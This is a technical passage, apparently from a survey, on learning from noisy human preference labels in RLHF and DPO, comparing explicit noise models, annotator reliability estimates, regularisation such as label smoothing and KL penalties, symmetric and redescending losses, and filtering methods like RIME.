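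Either correction can fail by chance, even when the flip rate is exactly right. Suppose the 90% pair receives ten labels, each with a 20% chance of being flipped. About half the time, eight or more will favour A. A recorded share of 80% or more corrects to a preference of at least 100%, so the best gap under both losses is infinite. The ordinary loss would have that problem only if all ten labels agreed, which happens 5% of the time. With 100 labels, the corrected gap is still infinite about one time in ten. The likelihood correction is gentler in these cases because it pushes the gap up less as the gap grows, while the unbiased loss keeps pushing.

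Toner and Storkey (2023), in *Label Noise*, show that a network can overfit under the likelihood correction even with the true noise model. In their example there are two classes, the clean labels are perfectly predictable, and 40% of the labels flip. A network that memorises every recorded label can reduce the ordinary loss to zero, but the corrected loss can't go below −ln 0.6, or 0.511. A model that predicted every clean label correctly but couldn't identify the flips would have a corrected loss of 0.673, so a corrected training loss below 0.673 suggests that the network has begun to memorise flips.

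Toner and Storkey set a floor under the training loss. When the average loss on a batch falls below the floor, the updates reverse until it rises again. They calculate the floor from the average noise rate, assuming that the clean labels are certain. Preference data needs a higher floor because people's choices vary even without flipped labels. At a 20% flip rate, the lowest possible average loss is 0.50 if the choice before flipping is certain, and 0.57 if people choose one response 90% of the time before flipping.

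A noise model doesn't remove the need for regularisation. Alongside their noise model, Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights and adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. The theory behind robust DPO likewise assumes a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

The two approaches can also be hard to tell apart. Toner and Storkey prove that some losses designed only to resist outliers contain an implicit noise model. One of them is generalised cross-entropy, (1 − pᵃ)/a, where a is a setting between 0 and 1. With two options, using it amounts to assuming that noise has multiplied every true reward gap by 1 − a, as a higher Bradley–Terry temperature would. For someone who favours explicit models, this is a reason to state the assumption and check whether it fits the labellers.

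### An error probability for each pair

A single flip rate can't describe labellers who are careful with short answers and careless with long ones. The likelihood correction extends easily to such cases, because each pair can have its own ε. It can then recover a preference that most labels contradict. For example, if the flip rate on one pair is 60%, a 90% preference is recorded as 42%, and the correction gives (0.42 − 0.6) / (1 − 1.2) = 0.9.

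The learner still has to estimate this pair's 60% flip rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) predict the rate with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of six numbers into a probability. The numbers are the average and the difference, across the two answers, of three quantities: the answer's length, the probability the language model assigns to it, and the reward that DPO implies for it. Long or improbable text is harder to read, so labellers may make more mistakes on it.

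The flip model's six inputs stay the same if the two answers swap places, so its estimate doesn't depend on which answer won. It estimates how unreliable labels are on pairs of a certain kind, while the preference model provides the evidence about the individual label. When the estimated flip rate is 50%, the label has no effect on the language model. Above 50%, the language model learns from the opposite of the recorded choice.

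Xu and colleagues train the two models together. The language model first learns from the labels for a while, since networks tend to pick up general patterns before they memorise errors. The flip model then trains on what the language model has learned, and after this warm-up the two take turns training. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, accuracy on clean pairs was 98.6% with the warm-up and 85.0% without it.

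The theory covers each model only when the other is already correct. One theorem shows that the preference model reaches the same solution as with clean data if the flip probabilities are correct. Another shows that the flip model converges quickly to the right answer if the preference model is correct. Neither covers the case where both models start out wrong, so the method relies on the warm-up to get one of them close enough.

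When the noise does follow the features, the gain can be large. Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, using a rule based on such features to choose the pairs, and trained a one-billion-parameter language model. Ordinary DPO picked the better answer in 51.9% of clean test pairs, close to chance, while their method did so in 70.8%. They gave the flip model only the length features, to imitate the mismatch between an estimated noise model and the real noise. The test still favoured their method, because the rule reversed whole groups of pairs that could be identified by measurable features. On the original labels, their method raised accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but its answers did no better than ordinary DPO's when compared with the starting model's.

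### Offsets for a few bad labels

Some errors have no pattern that features could predict. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) allow any label to be wrong for any reason, including malice, but assume that few are. They give each label i its own offset δᵢ, so that the probability of the recorded choice becomes σ(hᵢ + δᵢ). A large positive offset makes the recorded choice probable even when the rewards contradict it. Without a constraint, the offsets could fit every label whatever the rewards were, so the training loss includes an ℓ1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute offsets, which leaves most offsets at exactly zero.

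The best offset for the current rewards has a closed form:

δᵢ = max{0, ln(1/λ − 1) − hᵢ}.

If the reward gap already gives the recorded choice a probability of at least 1 − λ, the offset is zero and training proceeds as usual. Otherwise the offset raises that probability to 1 − λ. A label's pull on the rewards is one minus the probability, so it never exceeds λ. The method estimates a separate offset for each label, but it learns the same rewards as it would if the designers had clipped the influence of surprising labels.

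That is a different remedy from a correction for uniform flips, because no single limit λ recovers the true preferences when every pair is flipped at the same rate. With λ = 0.5, the recorded 74% becomes 82%, short of the true 90%. With λ = 0.28 it becomes 90%, but then a true preference of 60% comes out as 78% and one of 99% as 93%.

The guarantee also depends on the errors being rare. With n labels, s of them corrupt, and m separate rewards to estimate, Bukharin and colleagues bound the squared error by a constant times (4s + C₀m)/n, where C₀ is another constant. If s is no larger than m, the bound shrinks as fast as it would with clean labels. But if a fixed 20% of labels are wrong, s grows in proportion to n, and the 4s/n term stays at 0.8 however many labels are collected.

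Their robotics experiments show a similar limit. In one test, they reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons, where an error misleads the most. Scores are fractions of what an agent trained on the true reward earned. With an eighth of the labels reversed, the simulated four-legged Ant scored 0.75 under the ordinary loss and 0.82 with offsets. With a quarter reversed, it scored 0.21 and 0.26, so the offsets recovered very little of the lost performance.

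The method gave a positive offset to 1.2% of labels in Anthropic's dialogue dataset and 10.8% in a dataset of summaries. Claude 3 agreed with the human label less often on those pairs than on the rest, which suggests that the offsets find doubtful labels. These percentages don't measure how many labels are doubtful, because a smaller λ flags more of them. The Cleanlab estimate for the same dialogue data was 39%.

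### Reliability and negative trust for annotators

If a dataset records who gave each label, the learner can look for careless people instead of careless labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate a reliability η for each annotator, the probability that this person's label matches the correct one. They use expectation–maximisation, a standard method that alternates between estimating hidden facts and refitting the model to those estimates. The hidden fact here is whether each label is correct. Given the model's current probability p for the recorded choice, the probability w that the label is correct is

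w = ηp / [ηp + (1 − η)(1 − p)].

The language model then trains with weight w on the recorded choice and 1 − w on the opposite one. The annotator's new reliability is the average of w over all their labels.

Suppose an annotator is 80% reliable and the model correctly gives A a 90% chance of being preferred. A label for A is then correct with probability 97%, and a label for B with probability 31%. Using these probabilities as the weights w produces pulls on the reward gap of 0.07 and 0.21, the same as the likelihood correction with a 20% flip rate. Since 74% of the recorded labels are for A and 26% are for B, the average of w is 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31 = 0.80, so the estimated reliability stays at the correct value of 80%.

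Cao and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to the true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, provided that the model's probabilities match the true preferences. If the model had already learned the annotator's flipped labels and gave A a 74% chance, the same update would raise the estimate from 80% to 83%, and further updates would move it towards 100%, as if the annotator made no mistakes. Cao and colleagues therefore start from capable, already trained language models, and they acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to treat wrong labels as correct.

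When noise was added deliberately, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones, both for one annotator and for two with different error rates. On MultiPref, a dataset with 227 human annotators, the method found a reliable majority and a smaller group that it gave less weight. A Llama 3 model trained on those labels with the method had a length-adjusted win rate of 41.1% on an automatic test of answer quality, compared with 36.7% for ordinary DPO. Because ordinary DPO doesn't correct for noise at all, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distinguishing between annotators.

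Their main experiments used data without annotator names, so the method treated all the labels as one person's. This makes it the same as the likelihood correction with a single flip rate, except that it estimates the rate during training. The results were sensitive to the initial reliability. With an initial value of 90%, a Mistral model scored 35.5% on the same test, against 28.5% for ordinary DPO. Initial values of 55%, 75% and 99% all gave about 31%.

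An annotator with a reliability near zero is informative, because the learner can reverse everything that person says. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, build a robotics method around this possibility. They give each annotator k a trust weight αₖ and model that person's choices as

P(A chosen over B by annotator k) = σ(αₖ[r(A) − r(B)]).

A positive weight means the annotator tends to agree with the learned reward, a weight near zero means their choices look random, and a negative weight means they tend to choose the worse option. The method learns the weights together with the reward, using how well each annotator's labels match the current reward estimate. It requires a record of who gave each label, but the annotators don't have to judge the same pairs.

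Trust weights also model ordinary mistakes differently from flip rates. Halving αₖ has the same effect as doubling the Bradley–Terry temperature, so the extra errors fall mostly on close calls. The better model depends on whether annotators have trouble telling options apart or press the wrong button.

Reversing the labels of an annotator who is consistently wrong can recover a lot of information. Hosseini and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking task with five annotators and only 500 comparisons. With two reliable annotators and three who answered at random, the average score was 263. Replacing one of the random annotators with one who systematically preferred worse behaviour raised the score to 533. The advantage shrank with more labels and was gone by 3,000. In another task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into place. With three reliable annotators and one who systematically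 preferred worse behaviour, the system succeeded about 85% of the time, but without trust weights its success rate stayed near zero.

The formula can't identify which annotators are opponents, because it contains only the product of trust and reward gap. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust weight leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but a policy trained on the reversed rewards would pursue the worst behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide by starting with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for all behaviour, so that each annotator has the same influence on the first update. In tests with ten simulated annotators, this method learned the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered systematic opponents. With one reliable annotator and three opponents, it learned the reversed reward in all 200 runs.

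All the annotators in these tests were programs, and the opponents were wrong about the task. A person who usually disagrees with the majority may instead have a different standard. Hosseini and colleagues warn that their method could then override a legitimate minority view. If most annotators like detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones, the method may give that person negative trust and count each vote for a short answer as a vote for a long one.

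## The case for regularisation

How well a correction works depends on its noise model, but nobody knows how often annotators err or on which pairs, except when researchers flip labels on purpose. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, object that explicit noise estimation takes a lot of computation and may miss complicated errors. A wrong estimate also does harm. In the running example, where a 20% flip rate turns a 90% preference into a recorded 74%, assuming a rate of 26% or more pushes the reward gap towards infinity.

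Regularisation limits how closely the learner can fit its labels, so that it can't memorise all the bad ones. This doesn't require estimating the noise or recording who gave which label, and the limit also applies to errors that nobody anticipated. However, regularisation reduces the influence of correct labels too.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing trains the model towards a softened target, such as 90% for the recorded choice instead of 100%. With h as the reward gap in favour of the recorded choice and ℓ(h) as the ordinary loss, the smoothed loss is

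(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h).

Mitchell (2023) named the language-model version conservative DPO. Its ε setting limits confidence, though users often think of it as a guess at the flip rate.

Write p = σ(h) for the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice. Each label then pulls the gap up with strength 1 − ε − p, so training raises the gap while p is below 1 − ε and lowers it when p is above. On a pair with one label, training stops at log-odds of

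ln((1 − ε) / ε),

which is 2.20 at ε = 10% and 1.39 at ε = 20%. The ordinary loss has no stopping point. If the label is wrong, the model still learns the wrong choice, but the damage is finite. With β = 1 and ε = 10%, a DPO policy's odds of giving the worse answer rise ninefold and no further.

Smoothing doesn't undo the flips. When a pair has many labels and A wins a share q of them, the smoothed loss is lowest at (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q). With ε = 20%, the running example gives

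0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644.

The flips had already lowered the preference from 90% to 74%, and smoothing lowers it further to 64%. The reward gap falls from 2.20 to 1.05 and then to 0.59. Smoothing has the same formula as the flips, so smoothing with the true flip rate amounts to adding the noise a second time.

A poor choice of ε does limited harm, though. With a recorded preference of 74%, setting ε to 10%, 20% or 30% gives 69%, 64% or 60%, respectively. All three understate the preference, but no ε below one half can reverse it or make the gap infinite.

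Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, worked out when smoothing stops helping. If s is the best smoothing setting for clean labels, the best setting for labels flipped at rate ε is (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If s is 10%, the best setting is 5.6% at a 5% flip rate, zero at a 10% flip rate, and −17% at a 20% flip rate. A negative setting puts extra weight on the recorded choice and negative weight on the alternative. In tests on small classification datasets, the best setting also moved from positive to negative as the noise increased. Wei and colleagues explain that noisy labels are already smooth, so further smoothing makes them too smooth.

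Their formula assumes that the learner averages over many noisy labels. Most preference pairs have one label, and for a network that memorises each pair separately, the advice reverses. Take pairs with a true preference of 90% and a 20% flip rate. A single recorded label matches the choice that another, careful annotator would make with probability

0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.69.

The best prediction for the recorded choice is therefore 69%, so the best smoothing setting is 31%. Without flips, the match would be 82% and the best setting 18%, so here noise is a reason to smooth more. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about classifiers. When an item has very few labels, a classifier trained with loss correction can memorise a wrong one at full strength, so smoothing is safer. Correction does better once an item has enough labels for the majority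 to be right. Real networks fall between these cases because what they learn from one pair also affects their predictions for similar pairs.

### Penalties for leaving the starting model

The KL penalty limits the policy instead of the reward. Because the best policy weights each answer by e^(r/β), β determines how much an error in the reward can distort the policy. If wrong labels raise one answer's reward by 2, its odds against the other answers rise by a factor of 7.4 at β = 1 and 2.7 at β = 2. The stronger penalty also holds back real improvements, since a correct reward gap of 2.20 multiplies the odds by 9 at β = 1 but only by 3 at β = 2.

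A strong penalty also makes sense only if the starting model is good. Wu and colleagues show that the best β falls as the starting model gets worse, because the policy then has to move further to find good answers. In their test on film reviews, with low-quality text throughout the starting model's training data, β = 0.01 worked better than β = 0.1. But when 40% of the preference labels were flipped, no value of β they tried matched the results of training on clean labels.

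In DPO, the penalty can stop having any effect. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that if A wins every recorded comparison with B, fitting the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite reward gap. The factor e^(r/β) is then infinite for any β. Such unanimity is common in small samples. Even if people prefer A only 80% of the time, three labels will all favour A about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. In a test with three possible answers and one comparison of each pair, DPO put all its probability on the answer with two wins, however strong the penalty.

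Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which gives the gap a finite target. Let g be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the policy's odds of giving the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. IPO minimises

(g − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ is the strength of the KL penalty, the role that β plays in DPO. A unanimous preference multiplies the odds by e^(1/(2τ)), or 1.6 at τ = 1 and 148 at τ = 0.1. If the starting model gave both answers equal probability, the trained policy would give the preferred one 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1.

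Uniform flips shrink every IPO target in the same proportion, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model they shrink the largest gaps the most. A pair with a recorded share of q has an average target of (2q − 1)/(2τ), and flips at rate ε multiply 2q − 1 by 1 − 2ε. At τ = 1, a 20% flip rate lowers the target for the 90% pair from 0.40 to 0.24. With unlimited data, that flip rate has the same effect on IPO as raising τ from 1 to 1.67. It keeps the policy closer to the reference model without changing which answers the policy favours.

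Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suspect that a separate reward model gives ordinary RLHF some of this protection by accident. Reward models usually underfit, so the reward gaps between answers stay finite even where the labels are unanimous. DPO loses this safeguard. According to *Robust Preference Optimization Through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow towards infinity, and sometimes the probabilities of even the preferred answers fall to zero. The paper proposes training the policy to match the reward gaps of an explicit reward model. A pessimistic version optimises for the worst case among several plausible reward models, which the paper shows is equivalent to adding a further KL penalty. A KL penalty can therefore protect against possible errors in the reward model, even when nobody knows where they are.

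### Early stopping and dropout

Stopping early works because a single label takes a long time to produce an extreme gap by itself. Under the ordinary loss, the pull on a gap is 1 − p, which shrinks as the gap grows. If one label acts on one gap at a constant learning rate, the gap reaches 2.20 after 10 units of training but takes about 100 units in total to reach 4.60. Stopping after 10 units gives the same gap as label smoothing at 10%. A pattern shared by a hundred pairs gets a hundred such pulls at once and can grow far sooner, so for a while the network has learned the pattern but has barely begun to memorise individual labels.

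*Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation* (2021) cites a 2020 proof by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak that early stopping makes gradient descent robust to label noise, even in networks large enough to memorise everything. Dropout serves the same purpose by switching off random units at each training step. A few units can't reliably store one odd label if they are often switched off, so the network has to depend on features that many units share.

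These techniques don't address the cause of the noise. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023), which proposes an explicit noise model, criticises them for this, but also calls their robustness impressive in practice and suggests combining them with explicit methods.

### Losses that cancel uniform flips

Some losses have an exact guarantee against uniform flips and don't need to know the flip rate. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) calls a loss noise-tolerant if noisy and clean labels lead to the same minimiser. The paper's condition is that the losses for all possible labels sum to a constant. With two options, this means

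ℓ(h) + ℓ(−h) = K for every gap h.

The proof is short. Suppose that a clean label would give a loss of ℓ(h), and that it flips with probability ε. The average loss is then

(1 − ε)ℓ(h) + εℓ(−h) = (1 − ε)ℓ(h) + ε[K − ℓ(h)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(h) + εK.

The last term is the same for every reward function. If ε is below one half, 1 − 2ε is positive, so the same reward function gives the lowest average loss on both clean and noisy labels. The ordinary loss does not meet the condition because its two values sum to 1.39 at a gap of zero but 2.41 at a gap of 2.20.

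Accuracy meets the condition, because a prediction is right for exactly one of the two labels. With a 20% flip rate, a reward model that gets 90% of clean comparisons right will score 74% on noisy ones, and a model that gets 80% right will score 68%. Under uniform noise, developers can therefore use noisy held-out labels to choose when to stop training, provided they have enough of them.

Accuracy changes in jumps, so networks can't train on it directly. The sigmoid loss is a smooth substitute equal to 1 − p, the probability that the model gives to the option the annotator rejected. Its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude p(1 − p). If the model has the correct gap of 2.20, this magnitude is 0.09 whether a label agrees with the model or contradicts it. Under the ordinary loss, the gradient from a contradicting label is nine times as large as the gradient from an agreeing one.

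The drawback of symmetric losses is that they discard the size of preferences. When A wins 74% of the labels, the average sigmoid loss is 0.74(1 − p) + 0.26p, where p is the model's probability that A is preferred. This is lowest at p = 1, as it would be if A won 51% or 99%. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the loss preserves the ranking, but it can't recover how much better one answer is. For any majority preference, the loss is minimised by an infinite reward gap, so in DPO the KL penalty can't keep the policy near its starting point. Training needs another limit, such as a fixed number of steps.

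Symmetric losses are also harder to optimise. As with the likelihood correction, a confident early mistake can persist, because the correct labels that contradict it have almost no effect on training. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) reports that symmetric losses usually underfit. Convex losses, whose curves never bend downwards, are easier to minimise, but *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, only one useful convex loss is symmetric. This is the unhinged loss, 1 − h, which falls without limit as the gap grows. In the digit experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, it had the lowest accuracy of the five losses on clean labels.

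A proof that a loss function tolerates noisy labels applies to the average loss over unlimited data. With a finite dataset, a network can still memorise wrong labels late in training, and *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) warns that such a loss may not be fully effective in practice.

The proof for uniform flips also covers some unequal ones. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Symmetric Losses for Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, allow one error rate when the first answer is better and another when the second is. Which answer comes first is arbitrary, and swapping the two reverses both the label and the reward gap, so the loss stays the same. Suppose that the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, that annotators always label those pairs correctly, and that they get half of the others wrong. After random swaps, errors are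 equally common in both positions, at a rate of

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

The symmetric loss can then treat the noise as uniform. This handles annotators who tend to click on the left, as long as the pairs themselves are alike in both positions. It works less well for annotators who favour one model's writing, a motivating example from Nishimori and colleagues. The style moves with the answer when the order changes, so the errors still depend on content.

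When label errors depend on content, a symmetric loss weights each pair by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate. The weight is 0.6 at a 20% flip rate, 0.2 at 40%, and −0.2 at 60%. Confusing pairs therefore have less influence, and the model learns the wrong answer from pairs that most annotators get wrong. Nishimori and colleagues leave content-dependent noise to future work.

### Losses that ignore extreme contradictions

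Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for a range of datasets close to the one it has, in case that one is unrepresentative. Wu and colleagues apply the idea to wrong labels in a method they call Dr. DPO. Its loss is

−β′ ln(average of p^(1/β′)),

where p is again the probability of each recorded choice and β′ is a new setting. A very large β′ gives ordinary DPO. Smaller values reduce the influence of labels that the model considers improbable.

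Dr. DPO gives more weight to the labels that the model already fits, although Wu and colleagues describe it as optimising against the worst case. Conventional worst-case training would give more weight to badly fitted labels, including wrong ones. At β′ = 1 the loss is the negative logarithm of the average p, and minimising it over the whole dataset is the same as minimising the sigmoid loss. Dr. DPO at that setting therefore has the same guarantee against uniform flips as the sigmoid loss.

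Other robust versions of DPO have a different purpose. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), for example, addresses cases where users' preferences differ from the annotators'.

Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, object that existing losses let extreme label flips influence training. They want a loss to be "redescending", meaning that a label's influence returns to zero as the model's disagreement with it becomes extreme. By their analysis, DPO, IPO, conservative DPO, robust DPO and Dr. DPO all lack this property. Their alternative, Hölder-DPO, replaces the KL divergence between the data and the model with a family of divergences that are less sensitive to outliers. This multiplies each label's contribution to the gradient by p^γ, where p is the probability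 the model gives that label and γ is a positive parameter.

The table gives the pull of one label at different values of p. The Dr. DPO and Hölder-DPO rows omit factors that all labels in a batch share, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Loss | p = 90% | p = 50% | p = 10% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Conservative DPO, ε = 20% | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
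| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 (as sigmoid) | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Hölder-DPO, γ = 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The objection clearly applies to conservative DPO, where an extreme flip keeps most of its pull. It applies even more to IPO, whose squared loss pulls harder as the contradiction grows, although IPO's finite target makes very large gaps less likely. Whether it applies to Dr. DPO depends on the batch. With a single label in the batch, the logarithm and the power cancel, leaving ordinary DPO, so an extreme flip has its full effect. In a batch where most labels fit well, the pull is proportional to p^(1/β′)(1 − p), which falls to zero as the flip becomes more extreme.

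Hölder-DPO's guarantee assumes that a correct model would give flipped labels a probability close to zero. That is reasonable for clear comparisons, but if people prefer A 60% of the time, a correct model would still give a vote for A that was flipped to B a probability of 40%, and couldn't distinguish it from a genuine vote for B. A loss that ignores labels that strongly contradict the model will also ignore correct labels if the model is confidently wrong, so it works best when training begins from a good model.

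All these losses give each pair a single weight. *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too coarse, because a rejected answer can contain sound reasoning and a chosen one can contain mistakes. Its method compares the two answers token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). It gives less weight to positions where the rejected answer's token ranks unusually high in probability compared with the chosen answer's.

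### Unstable pairs and sparse rewards

Two methods from February 2026 use signals other than a high loss to identify problematic pairs. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, propose geometric anchoring, which tests how easily a small change to the language model would undo what it has learned about a pair. For each batch, the method finds the parameter change that would most quickly reduce the average margin between chosen and rejected answers. It takes a small step in that direction to reach a temporary model, the "anchor", and measures how far each pair's margin falls. Pairs with a large fall, or "anchor gap", get less weight in the real update. The method does not estimate a flip rate or classify any label as wrong.

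In tests with deliberately corrupted labels, Cho and colleagues found that corrupted pairs were overrepresented among those with the lowest weights. The mathematics doesn't guarantee this. To a first approximation, a pair's anchor gap depends on how strongly its update points in the same direction as the batch's. Flipping a label reverses the pair's update, so a pair whose flipped label contradicts the rest of the batch should have a negative anchor gap and get more weight. The method must therefore rely on wrong labels being unstable in some other way, such as requiring large or sharply curved changes to the model. Cho and colleagues don't claim a general guarantee of robustness.

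Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, restrict what the reward model can represent. They build an answer's reward from non-negative factors, multiplying each factor's strength in that answer by its overall importance and adding the results. Strength and importance each have a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the designers expect before seeing any labels. Under these priors, most strengths and importances are near zero, and the training loss penalises departures from the priors. A factor that helps to explain only a few stray labels is then unlikely to improve the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

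The restriction should help most against accidental patterns. But if annotators consistently reward long answers, a length factor will predict many labels and can easily improve the fit enough to be kept despite the restriction. The method still uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula for choices, with no flip rate, so it cannot distinguish a shared bias from a shared preference.

### Where the two approaches overlap

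Label smoothing has a direct mathematical link to the noise-aware likelihood, −ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)]. Chowdhury and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, which here implies that the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, to show that

−ln[(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)] ≤ −(1 − ε) ln p − ε ln(1 − p).

The right-hand side is the smoothed loss, so smoothing minimises an upper bound on the loss that a noise model would use. The bound is exact at p = 50% but loose for confident predictions. With ε = 20% and p = 90%, the noise-aware loss is 0.30 and the smoothed loss is 0.54. Because smoothing penalises confidence more, it turns the recorded 74% into 64%, while the noise model turns it into 90%.

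The smoothed loss contrasts even more plainly with the unbiased loss in robust DPO. Since ℓ(−h) = ℓ(h) + h, the smoothed loss equals ℓ(h) + εh, while the unbiased loss is ℓ(h) − εh/(1 − 2ε). The smoothed loss therefore adds a penalty that grows with the gap h, and the unbiased loss subtracts one. Wei and colleagues likewise classify loss correction as negative smoothing.

Symmetric losses are closely related to noise models. When the flip rate ε is zero, the noise-aware likelihood is the ordinary loss. As ε approaches one half, it becomes a constant minus a small multiple of p, which has the same minimiser as the sigmoid loss. A developer who chooses the sigmoid loss is in effect assuming the highest level of uniform noise that still leaves some information in the labels. The noise-aware likelihood is also redescending for any flip rate between zero and one half, although Fujisawa and colleagues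 did not include it among the losses they examined. Shoham, Avidor and Israel (2021) prove in *An Exploration into why Output Regularization Mitigates Label Noise* that losses with penalties such as label smoothing become symmetric as the penalty grows without limit. Heavy smoothing keeps the gaps near zero, where the ordinary loss is nearly symmetric.

Some methods draw on both noise modelling and regularisation. Hölder-DPO limits the influence of wrong labels and also estimates their share. PORT's theory starts with a weight that depends on each pair's flip probability, but because that probability is unknown, PORT uses the ranking of token probabilities instead.

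Many penalties also amount to prior beliefs about the reward or the policy. The ordinary loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the labels. If the negative logarithm of a prior is added, minimising the total gives the most probable reward given the labels and the prior. For example, a penalty on squared network weights corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. For the KL penalty, the starting model is the prior and e^(r/β) is the evidence. *DPO-PRO*, another distributionally robust method, is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. *Variational Learning Induces Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) connects smoothing to Bayesian training, which learns a distribution over network weights instead of a single setting.

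Unlike a true prior, ordinary label smoothing keeps the same influence as labels accumulate. On a pair with one label, smoothing at 10% has the same effect as a prior that adds an eighth of an imaginary vote to each side. With a hundred labels, of which 74 favour A, that prior would barely matter, and the estimate would be 73.9%. Smoothing at 10% would now be equivalent to adding 12.5 imaginary votes to each side, and the estimate would stay at 69% however many more labels arrived in the same proportion.

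## The case for filtering or flipping suspect labels

Label smoothing and KL penalties weaken the influence of every label, including the correct ones. Filtering methods try to avoid this by finding the wrong labels and dropping them. Flipping a wrong label can be even better, because when there are only two options, the opposite of a wrong label is the correct one. Both filtering and flipping require identifying the wrong labels without knowing the correct ones, which is difficult.

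### Why surprising labels are suspect

Supporters of filtering rely on a finding from *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) that image classifiers can memorise noise but learn simple patterns first. The paper compared networks trained on real data with networks trained on random labels or random images. In one test, a small network made a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. On real images it got some examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time, so the easy examples probably share patterns that any such network picks up quickly. Examples in the random data differed much less in difficulty.

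*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes a network trained on small photographs with 40% of the labels flipped at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs, and only later did it memorise the wrong labels. Until a network memorises a wrong label, that label has a high loss because it contradicts what the network has learned from the other labels. Filtering methods therefore keep the labels with a small loss and treat the rest as suspect. *ChronoSelect* (2025) calls this principle a cornerstone of a vast number of noisy-label methods.

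For the most surprising labels, the argument barely depends on the flip rate. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice, and suppose that the model's probabilities are accurate. By the formula that Cao and colleagues use to weight labels, the label is then more likely wrong than right whenever

p < ε.

A label with p = 0.1% is suspect if more than one label in a thousand is flipped, and every noise estimate for real preference data is well above that. The chance that such a label is correct is 1.9% at a 5% flip rate and 0.15% at a 40% flip rate. But for a label with p = 30%, the chance falls from 89% to 39% between the same two flip rates. A filter therefore needs a rough estimate of the error rate to handle these mildly surprising labels well.

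### How RIME sorts labels

RIME, the robotics method by Cheng and colleagues, applies the small-loss argument while the agent is still learning. It measures the KL divergence between each label and the reward model's prediction. When a label marks one option as preferred, this divergence equals the ordinary loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives that option.

The threshold for keeping a label comes from a short proof. Suppose that no correct label has a loss above ρ. The model then gives the right choice a probability of at least e^(−ρ) on those pairs, so it gives the wrong choice at most 1 − e^(−ρ). If someone flips one of these labels, its loss must be at least

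−ln(1 − e^(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

With ρ = 0.1, correct labels have losses of at most 0.1 and flipped ones have losses of at least 2.35, so the two groups are easy to separate. The two limits meet at ρ = 0.69, where the model gives some correct labels only a 50% chance, and above that value the groups can overlap. The proof therefore guarantees a clean separation only when the model already gives the right clip a better than 50% chance in every correctly labelled pair.

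A real learner doesn't know which labels are correct, so RIME sets ρ to the largest divergence among the labels it trained on in the previous round. It also adds a margin for unfamiliar clips, since the agent's behaviour keeps changing. The full threshold is

−ln ρ + ρ/2 + β_t · s,

where s is the standard deviation of the divergences and β_t falls from 3 to 1 during training. The filter is lenient at first and becomes stricter.

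RIME reverses a label if its divergence exceeds 3 ln 10, or 6.9, which means that the model gives the recorded choice a probability below one in a thousand. On Walker, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to walk, the lower threshold settled at 0.972. Labels then fall into three groups:

| Probability of the recorded choice | Divergence | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Above 38% | Below 0.972 | Keep |
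| 0.1% to 38% | 0.972 to 6.9 | Drop |
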